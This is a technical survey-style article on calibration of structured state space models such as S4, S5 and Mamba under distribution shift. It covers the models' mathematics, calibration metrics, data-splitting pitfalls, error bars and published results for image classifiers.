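# Calibration of structured state space models under distribution shift

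## How a structured state space model makes a prediction, and what calibration means

A structured state space model (SSM) is a neural network layer for sequences such as speech, text, sensor readings or hospital records. It processes one element at a time and summarizes everything so far in a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. Networks built from these layers classify, forecast and generate text, and many of them attach a probability or an interval to the answer. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a well-calibrated model makes many predictions with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that is well calibrated on data like its training data can become poorly calibrated when the data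 change, even if its weights stay the same.

### From a differential equation to a layer

The mathematics is old and comes from control engineering. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, turned it into a practical layer called S4. The starting point is a pair of equations in continuous time:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x(t) is the input signal, h(t) is the hidden state, and y(t) is the output. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, B determines how the input affects the state, and C determines how the state affects the output. Training adjusts all three matrices.

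Real sequences arrive in separate steps, so the layer needs a step-by-step version of these equations. The conversion, called discretisation, uses a step size Δ, the stretch of continuous time that one input stands for. The most common rule, zero-order hold, treats the input as constant during the step and gives

h_t = Ā h_{t−1} + B̄ x_t,  y_t = C h_t

with Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I) ΔB.

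For example, if the state has a single entry, with A = −1 and B = 1, then Ā = e^(−Δ) and B̄ = 1 − e^(−Δ), so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new input. With Δ = 0.1, the layer keeps about 90% of the old state at each input, and 37% of the original content remains after ten inputs. With Δ = 2, it keeps about 14% at each input, and less than 2% remains after two. Larger layers hold many such entries with different decay rates. In general, long memory requires the eigenvalues of Ā to lie inside the unit circle but very close to its edge (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024, *State Space Models as Foundation Models*).

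Zero-order hold is only one of several rules in use. S4 uses the bilinear rule, which approximates the exponential by a fraction. The paper that introduced Mamba, the best-known later SSM, gives zero-order hold. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code does something simpler and multiplies the input by Δ alone. For the one-entry example the three rules give these weights:

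| Rule | Model | Δ = 0.1: old state, new input | Δ = 2: old state, new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hold | S5 | 0.905, 0.095 | 0.135, 0.865 |
| Bilinear | S4 | 0.905, 0.095 | 0, 1 |
| Exponential-Euler | Mamba (released code) | 0.905, 0.100 | 0.135, 2.000 |

The choice of rule matters mainly when the step size is large. Under the first two rules, a constant input of 1 drives the state to 1 at any step size, but under the rule in Mamba's code, the state settles at about 2.3 when Δ = 2. The zero-order-hold formula can therefore mispredict Mamba's state at large steps, although the decay factor exp(ΔA) is the same in both.

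### S4, S5 and Mamba

In S4 the matrices and the step size are the same at every position. Unrolling the recurrence then gives

y_k = C B̄ x_k + C Ā B̄ x_{k−1} + C Ā² B̄ x_{k−2} + …

Each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights depend only on how far back an input lies. In the example with Δ = 0.1 and C = 1, the weights are 0.095, 0.086, 0.078 and so on. This sum is a convolution, so a computer can evaluate it for a whole training sequence at once. During generation, the same layer runs one step at a time. S4 initialises A to the HiPPO matrix, which is designed to make the state store the history of the input. Gu and colleagues report that replacing a random matrix with this one raised an earlier SSM's accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits presented as a sequence. S4 runs a separate small system for each input channel and mixes the results afterwards.

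S5, introduced in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022), replaces S4's collection of systems with a single system that takes all channels together. It also uses a parallel scan instead of a convolution. Two successive updates, h → a₁h + b₁ and then h → a₂h + b₂, combine into one update of the same form, h → a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂). A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and process a long sequence in few rounds. The updates can differ from step to step, so S5 can use a different Ā at each position, whereas S4's convolution requires evenly spaced inputs and constant matrices.

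Mamba makes heavy use of that freedom. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, compute Δ, B and C from the current input, which makes the model a selective SSM. The matrix A stays constant after training, but it acts only through exp(ΔA), so the rate of forgetting now varies with the input too. The one-entry case shows how. Mamba passes a linear function of the input, z, through the softplus function to get Δ = log(1 + e^z). With A = −1 the fraction of the state that survives is exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^z), and the zero-order-hold update becomes

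h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t,  where g_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t)).

This is the same gate used in older recurrent networks. Raising z from about −2.25 to about 1.85 increases Δ from 0.1 to 2 and reduces the share of its state that the layer keeps from 90% to 14%.

Selectivity helps because it lets the model ignore irrelevant inputs. Gu and Dao tested this on a copying task in which the symbols to remember sit at random positions among irrelevant ones. Replacing S4 layers with selective ones raised the network's accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. Selective layers can't be computed as a convolution, because their matrices change from step to step. Mamba-3, the 2026 successor, keeps the selective recurrence and adds complex-valued states and a more accurate rule for the input term.

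### Where the probability comes from

Given the inputs and the weights, the state is a single vector with no variance, and nothing computed so far is a probability. A network stacks several SSM layers with nonlinear operations between them, and a final output layer turns the last result into a prediction. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) lists the steps for a small Mamba language model on binary sequences: an embedding, a Mamba layer, a small feed-forward network, a linear map to a score, and finally the conversion of that score to a probability.

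With several classes, the usual last step is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores leaves the first class on top but raises its probability to 87%, so a network can rank the classes correctly and still state the wrong confidence because its scores are on the wrong scale. For forecasts of a quantity, a network can have two outputs, one for the mean and one for the variance. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes this as a two-head architecture. A mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, read as a normal distribution, give a 90% interval from 16.7 to 23.3. A network that outputs only the mean has no stated uncertainty to calibrate until someone adds an interval.

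*Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) states that S4, S5, Mamba and related models do not explicitly represent the uncertainty of their state. The one-entry example shows how information about variability can get lost. With Δ = 0.1, a constant input of 0.5 brings the state to 0.5, while an input that alternates between 0 and 1 keeps the state between 0.475 and 0.525. The two states are nearly the same, although one input is constant and the other varies widely. A real network has many state entries and nonlinear layers, and it can learn to use some of them to track how much the input varies. The output layer can then widen its interval accordingly. But the network learns this behaviour from the training data, and the equations do not guarantee that it will become less confident when its evidence is poor or unusual.

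The name invites confusion here. In statistics and control, "state space model" usually means a probabilistic model:

z_t = A z_{t−1} + noise,  o_t = C z_t + noise

In state space models from statistics, the state z_t is an unobserved random quantity, and the data o_t are noisy evidence about it. The Kalman filter is the classical method for inferring that state, and it returns a variance with each estimate. In S4 or Mamba, the input drives the state directly, so the state does not need to be inferred. Shaj and colleagues call the first reading observation and the second control. Gu and Dao list other uses of the term "state space model", from hidden Markov models to reinforcement learning, and reserve the abbreviation SSM for the structured kind. An ordinary structured SSM does not provide the uncertainty estimates that a reader who knows state space models from statistics will expect.

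### What calibration asks for

The standard definition for classifiers is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let Ŷ be the predicted class, P̂ the confidence in it and Y the true class. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident; if 95 are, it is underconfident. This definition uses only the probability of the predicted class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes stricter definitions. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probability, taken by itself, to match that class's frequency, and multi-class calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies of all the classes. The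 difference can matter in practice because two outputs may give "no creature on the road" the same 70% but split the remaining 30% very differently between a person and an animal.

The same idea applies to forecast intervals. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines calibration for regression as a match between predicted intervals and those found in the data. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, and the percentage of the time it actually does is its coverage. If coverage is only 70%, the intervals are too narrow. Coverage is an average, so it can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, if calm and stormy days are equally common, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value on 99% of calm days and 81% of stormy days has an overall coverage of exactly 90%.

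The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels. Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a population of cases, and a good result on last year's test set does not guarantee a good result on other data. If the stormy days become more frequent, the forecaster's coverage falls, even though it behaves the same way on each kind of day.

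Calibration is also different from accuracy. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it can't tell the cats from the other pictures. Guo and colleagues show that a more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. They compared LeNet, a small image classifier designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on the same 100-class dataset. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, whereas LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

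Calibration also does not measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to every answer it gets right and 95% to every answer it gets wrong. Sorting by confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but the model is poorly calibrated because none of its 95% answers are right. The cat model's constant 70% is correct on average but useless for sorting. Which property matters depends on the use. A hospital that sends the least certain 5% of cases to a doctor needs good ranking. If it instead sends every case below 90% confidence, it needs answers given 90% confidence to be right about 90% of the time.

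### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, repeated ruler measurements of a table differ, and taking more of them doesn't make each one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If a classifier trains on 100 dogs and one cat, its uncertainty about cats is epistemic, and more pictures of cats would reduce it.

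The textbook test for telling epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is whether more data would reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this test fails when the extra data is of the same kind as the training data. In the proof, all training cases are of one type, and their labels are coin flips. A hidden bit decides the label of a second type of case, which never occurs in training. More data of the first type gives no information about that bit, but one example of the second type reveals it. Distribution shift can put a forecaster in much the same position. If it was trained on a pump in normal operation, another year of normal operation may not teach it what happens after a valve fails.

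Researchers also disagree about whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is coherent. A popular formula averages the predictions of several models, or of one model with random weights, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. The remainder is treated as epistemic uncertainty. If two models both give an event a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction has an entropy of one bit and the remainder is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but 0.53 of the bit comes from their disagreement. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use each of the two words for several distinct quantities, and that this remainder can be a poor estimate of how far more data would reduce the uncertainty. Young adds that disagreement between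 separately trained networks can reflect the training procedure more than a gap in knowledge.

The distinction is still a useful rough guide to causes, but the formula does not measure them. The formula can't be applied to a single SSM with a softmax, which produces only one distribution per input. A 50% in that distribution may mean that the outcome is as random as a coin toss or that the input is unlike anything in training.

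### The shifts that matter for sequences

X is the input sequence and Y is what the model predicts. The first three shifts below are standard in machine learning. The last two are often special cases of the first, but are worth treating separately because they act directly on the recurrence.

- Changed input values, or covariate shift: the distribution of X changes and the relation of Y to X stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night.
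- Changed label frequencies, or label shift: some outcomes become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each outcome look as they did before. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, find an example in abstracts of scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025, where the mix of subject categories moves over the years.
- A changed relation between input and label, or concept shift: the same input now leads to a different outcome. A price cap could do this to a forecaster of electricity demand, if households use more power than before at the same temperature and hour.
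- Greater length: the sequences in use are longer than those in training. Gu and Dao trained small models on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on up to 1,048,576. On this artificial recall task Mamba stayed perfectly accurate, and no other method held up beyond twice the training length. They measured accuracy there and did not report calibration.
- Changed sampling times: observations arrive at a different rate or on a different pattern. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, study intensive-care patients, for whom the timing and choice of laboratory tests differ between weekdays and weekends. The gaps are informative in themselves, since staff order tests according to how ill a patient seems.

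Label shift is the simplest example of how a model can lose calibration without changing. Suppose a fault detector is calibrated on data in which half the sequences contain a fault. An output of 80% then means the odds of a fault are four to one. If only one sequence in ten contains a fault, the same evidence supports odds of four to nine, or about 31%, but the detector still outputs 80%.

Holzinger and Colletti note that the forms of drift usually occur in combination, and even textbook examples can be hard to classify. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists replacing or recalibrating a sensor as covariate shift, but this can also change the relation between input and outcome. If the new sensor reads two degrees high, for example, a reading of 20 now means a true temperature of 18.

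A shift can begin partway through a sequence, leaving the state with a mix of information from before and after it. In the one-entry example with Δ = 0.1, 37% of the state still comes from before the shift when ten more inputs have arrived, and 5% does after thirty. With Δ = 2, almost none does after two. In a selective SSM, the shifted inputs also determine Δ, and therefore how quickly the old information fades.

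## How to measure calibration when the data shift

Measuring calibration under shift takes five steps, in this order: define which model output to test, hold out shifted data to test it on, choose the measures, split the results into groups, and put error bars on them. Most of the measures come from work on other neural networks and from weather and epidemic forecasting, and they apply to SSMs unchanged. The main difficulties with sequences are splitting the data and working out how much independent evidence they contain.

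### Fixing the prediction

An SSM can give an output at every position, so "the model's confidence" is ambiguous until the evaluator specifies which outputs to use. For a fault detector, the evaluator could use the probability after the last reading, the probability after every reading, or the highest probability in the recording, and calibration can differ a lot between these choices. For a forecaster, the evaluator must also specify a horizon, such as one hour ahead.

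The test should also specify the model's starting state, which should match deployment. If the deployed model runs continuously, the test should let the state build up over a warm-up period before counting any predictions. If it restarts with each patient, the test should start each patient from an empty state. The weights, the preprocessing and any correction of the probabilities should then stay fixed, because otherwise a change in the results could come from the model rather than the data.

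### Holding out data that have shifted

Researchers usually cut long recordings into fixed-length windows before giving them to a network. If each window has L samples and starts s samples after the previous one, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their content. With windows of 700 samples and a step of one, the overlap is 99.86%. A random split puts some of these near-copies in the training set and others in the test set, so almost all of the test data also appears in the training data. It also draws both sets from the same days, devices and people, so the result doesn't reflect drift from one day, device or person to another.

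In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to recognise locations in an old silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. Over 112 configurations, the median precision was 0.992 on a random split. It fell to 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and to 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was new as well. Excluding the 16 configurations that failed everywhere, the ranking on the random split had no correlation with the ranking under either shift, so it was no help in choosing a model. For example, adding the phone's orientation to the most informative inputs improved results on the random split but worsened them under shift.

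Platte and colleagues measured precision, not calibration, but leakage should make calibration look better too, because a network tends to be both confident and right about windows it has memorised. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar problem in forecasting, where making the windows before splitting the data made LSTM forecasters' errors look too small, particularly at longer horizons.

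The remedy in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) is to cut the signal into contiguous chunks and assign whole chunks to training or testing before making windows. To expose drift, the test chunks must also come later than the training chunks. Even this split can leak information through windows that straddle the boundary, normalisation constants computed from the whole recording, and alarm thresholds tuned on the test data, all listed in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems. Splitting by time also cannot fix a problem described in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026). Each class in one of its datasets comes from its own recording session, so a detector may learn to recognise the session instead of the attack.

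Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that most studies of calibration under shift use only artificial corruptions, and that their findings may not hold for natural shifts. They tested on changes of scanner, staining protocol, location and population instead. For a sequence model, the equivalents are a new sensor, a new hospital or a later year. Artificial noise and deleted readings are still useful for finding a cause, since they change one thing at a time. Natural shifts can change several things at once. The last stage of the mine study used recordings made 34 months later, but with a new phone and a new person, so the loss can't be attributed to time alone.

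Every test also needs an unshifted held-out set, because the calibration error on shifted data alone does not show how much of the error came from the shift. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier had a calibration error of 1.5% on data like its training data and 16.2% on digits from another source.

### Measures for classifiers

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

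ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of predictions in bin k and n is the total.

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.90, of which 51 are correct, and 40 at confidence 0.60, of which 30 are correct. The accuracies are 0.85 and 0.75, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, and

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the single number does not show this. With only one bin, the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.81 and the ECE 0.03.

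ECE also doesn't measure whether the predictions are useful. The model from the previous section that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but the Brier score and log loss both penalise it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. Both are proper scoring rules, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution the outcome comes from. Some authors define the scores so that higher is better, but here lower is better except where noted.

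In the example, the Brier score for whether each of the 100 answers was right is 0.162. It would have been 0.1515 if the model had stated confidences of 0.85 and 0.75 instead. The difference, 0.0105, is the average squared calibration gap, and the remaining 0.1515 reflects how hard it is to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same correction lowers log loss from 0.506 to 0.479. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so a few confidently wrong predictions can dominate it.

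Proper scores depend on both calibration and the difficulty of the inputs, so a worse score on shifted data does not prove worse calibration. A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09. If its confidence falls to 0.7 on harder inputs and it is right 70% of the time, the score rises to 0.21 even though the model is still calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one, so that an uninformative constant prediction can't score well. It makes sense to report all three for a test under shift, along with the reliability diagram.

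### Why ECE misleads in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model will have gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If a bin holds ten predictions, all at confidence 0.8, then on average 8 are right, but any one sample may have 7 or 9, and the average size of the gap is about 0.10. Because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in different bins can't cancel, so the measured ECE comes out above zero even though the true error is zero.

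Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from the curves, so they knew the true error. They used a squared version of the gap, so their figures do not carry over to the formula above, but the cause of the bias is the same. With 200 test cases, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidences were distributed. With 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured error of about 2%. In a separate simulation, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

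The number and placement of the bins matter too. More bins mean fewer cases in each and more noise, while too few bins let real errors cancel, as in the one-bin calculation above. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that this fairly arbitrary choice lets an analyst fudge the results, deliberately or not. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave consistently less bias than bins of equal width, because most of a network's confidences lie near 1 and the lower bins are almost empty. They also proposed adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) instead estimates the bias and subtracts it. In the simulations, this subtraction worked better than adding bins for perfectly calibrated models but worse for realistic ones. For three of the ten classifiers, the best recalibration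 method depended on whether it was judged by the standard ECE or the new measure.

Shifted test sets are often small, and ECE tends to be higher on small samples. If the unshifted set has 10,000 cases and the shifted set has 300, the shifted ECE will tend to be higher even if calibration is the same. A fairer comparison is to draw many random subsets of 300 from the unshifted data, compute the ECE of each, and check whether the shifted ECE lies outside their range. Differences in sample size can also distort comparisons between published ECE figures, including those for SSMs that classify images.

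### Measures for forecasts

Coverage, the basic check on a forecast interval, misleads without the width, because a forecaster can reach any target with intervals that nobody could use. The interval score combines the two. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for an interval from l to u with a target coverage of 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, if y falls outside)

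For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the true value falls outside the interval counts as much as 20 units of width. The table below assumes that the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 every day.

| Stated 90% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 22 | 68% | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| 16.7 to 23.3 | 90% | 6.6 | 8.3 |
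| 10 to 30 | almost 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 to 30 on nine days in ten, exactly 20 on the tenth | 90% | 18.0 | 21.2 |

The second and fourth forecasters have the same coverage, but the fourth has the worst score in the table. Coverage alone is therefore not enough to evaluate conformal methods, which adjust intervals to reach a chosen coverage but do not by themselves guarantee useful widths.

A forecaster that outputs quantiles needs to be scored with the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q at level τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if the true value y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At the 95% level, a true value one unit above the quantile gives a loss of 0.95 and one unit below gives 0.05, so the best q is one that the true value exceeds only 5% of the time. For an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, the interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, multiplied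 by 2/α. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) leaves out the multiplier, which makes its scores for 90% intervals 20 times smaller than Bracher's, so readers need to check for the multiplier before comparing scores from different papers.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. If F(x) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

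where the bracket is 1 for x at or above the true value and 0 below it. It equals twice the average pinball loss over all levels, and for a forecast of a single number it reduces to the absolute error. Both CRPS and the interval score are in the units of the outcome. If electricity demand doubles in size and spread and the forecasts follow it perfectly, both scores double while coverage stays at 90%.

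After a shift, true values often fall far into the tails of the forecast, where the log score and CRPS can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The first has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69, higher is better) because its wider spread gives 190 slightly more probability. The second has the better weighted average of interval scores, which approximates CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, lower is better), because its quantiles are closer to 190. They suggest that closeness is the more useful criterion for decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare, and that the log score suits cases where a single badly wrong forecast does serious harm.

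### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some shifted inputs, such as a new kind of fault, belong to none of the model's classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag these inputs. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate over all thresholds. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

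Three common scores use what a trained classifier already computes:

- Maximum softmax probability: the confidence in the top class, with low values counting as OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced it as a baseline.
- Energy: −log Σ exp(f_c), where f_c is the raw score for class c before the softmax. High energy counts as OOD. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are −2.4 and −12.4, so energy keeps information that the softmax discards.
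- Feature distance: how far the input's feature vector, taken just before the output layer, lies from the nearest class average in the training data. The Mahalanobis version measures each direction relative to how much the training features vary along it.

None of these detectors is best on all data. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Mahalanobis distance gave far fewer false alarms than energy on some image collections and far more on others. A detector with a good AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a deployed detector runs at one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore also reports how many familiar inputs trigger a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. On the hard image benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best of 21 detectors had a false-positive rate of 64.4%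 at 95% detection. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 materials-prediction settings, and every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's features are inherently unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and an unfamiliar input may not differ in those. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs, which gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

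A model can detect OOD inputs perfectly and still be miscalibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In an example from *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a model gives two familiar inputs confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 and two OOD inputs 0.80 and 0.85. The AUROC is 1, yet the model is at least 80% confident in answers that can't be right. If it gave the OOD inputs 0.10 and 0.15 instead, the AUROC would be the same. A calibrated model can also be poor at detection. If a new microphone adds a hiss that does not affect speech recognition, the model may stay accurate and calibrated, and its confidence will then barely separate the new recordings from the old. In general, detection and calibration can differ because the ideal OOD score is the ratio of an input's probability density under the new distribution to its density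 under the training distribution, which does not depend on the model's prediction errors (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026).

### Splitting by position and by elapsed time

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every prediction in a sequence. It is right 90% of the time in the first half of each sequence and 70% in the second. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so the pooled ECE is 0, even though the confidence is off by 0.10 in both halves. The pooled Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.16, the same as for a model that is right 80% of the time in both halves. If the model later runs on longer sequences, so that three quarters of its predictions come from the less accurate part, its overall accuracy falls to 75% and its pooled ECE rises to 0.05, even though its confidence and accuracy within each part haven't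 changed.

An SSM's calibration probably varies with position in the sequence, because the state holds little evidence early on and has later lost some of what came first. The test should therefore report calibration separately for each band of positions. Only long sequences contribute to the late bands, and these may come from sicker patients or busier machines, so the comparison should also be run on just the sequences that reach the last band.

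Calibration should also be measured separately by time since the last observation. For example, 90% intervals for a patient's blood pressure can have the right coverage overall but be too narrow when the last reading was long ago, which is when the doctor has the least other information. For forecasts, Bracher and colleagues also advise reporting average scores separately by horizon, since the longest horizons can dominate an overall average. When the start of a shift is known, it is also useful to split results by time since that start, because the model's state still carries inputs from before the shift for a while.

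Splitting the data into groups leaves fewer cases in each, which worsens the bias of expected calibration error (ECE). Average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign kept, avoids this bias because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. The sign also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on that group. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results, since among twenty groups one or two will look bad by chance.

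### Error bars

Overlapping windows make a test set seem to contain more evidence than it does, even when no test subject appears in the training data. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With 75% overlap, treating the windows as independent produced a false difference 16.9% of the time, and a standard correction for correlated neighbours reduced this to 7.2%. On real data from wearable sensors, the same overlap nearly quadrupled the number of windows but multiplied the effective sample size by only 1.75 to 1.94.

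The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. When Shi and colleagues simulated a claim about people not yet seen, the correction for neighbouring windows still gave false differences 66.2% of the time. Averaging within each person before comparing people lowered the rate to 5.5%. They studied accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to calibration. A test with 500 windows from each of 40 patients has 20,000 predictions, but only 40 independent units for a claim about new patients. A simple way to get error bars is to draw 40 patients at random with replacement, recompute the measure from all their windows, and repeat many times. The spread of the results shows the sampling noise, but resampling does not remove the bias of ECE.

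Those error bars describe one trained network. A claim about an architecture, for example that Mamba is better calibrated than an LSTM, also requires several training runs of each. In the mine study, one configuration clearly passed a test of its average over repeated runs, yet the worst 5% of those runs had less than a tenth of the precision expected by chance.

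## What has been measured in unmodified models

The published measurements do not show that SSMs are harder to calibrate than other networks, but there are too few to rule it out. One study of image classifiers compares calibration on familiar and shifted images. Two studies of hospital records report calibration errors or Brier scores for both Mamba and transformers. Many more studies measure accuracy under shift, but accuracy does not show whether a model is well calibrated.

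### Image classifiers

An SSM reads sequences, so an image model built from one must first turn the picture into a sequence. VMamba cuts the image into patches and scans them along four paths: downwards, upwards, left to right and right to left. MambaVision combines Mamba and transformer layers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared both with two transformers (ViT and Swin) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), each in Tiny, Small and Base sizes. All the models classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

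The study computes ECE with 15 bins on ImageNet and four variants. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs meant to follow the same distribution. ImageNet-S contains sketches, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Malik and colleagues call the last three out-of-distribution, but the objects in them still belong to ImageNet's classes, so every image has a correct label.

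ViT had a low ECE on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and a much higher one on the other three sets. The Base model was an exception, which Malik and colleagues attribute to its pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k. MambaVision, a hybrid model, showed the reverse pattern, with a relatively high ECE on the first two sets and a much lower one on the other three. Malik and colleagues suggest that combining transformers with other components may improve calibration under shift. They give the ECE values in charts, and they draw no conclusion in their written findings about VMamba, the only pure SSM in the comparison.

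The accuracies from the same study, in percent, show how large the shifts are:

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | S (sketches) | R (renditions) | A (hard photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 82.3 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 12.1 |
| MambaVision-T | 82.1 | 71.5 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 13.4 |
| ViT-T | 75.4 | 63.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 3.3 |
| Swin-T | 80.9 | 69.3 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.9 | 70.7 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 10.5 |
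| VMamba-B | 83.8 | 73.2 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 18.4 |
| MambaVision-B | 84.0 | 73.8 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B | 84.4 | 73.8 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 24.1 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 72.1 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 18.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 73.7 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 18.2 |

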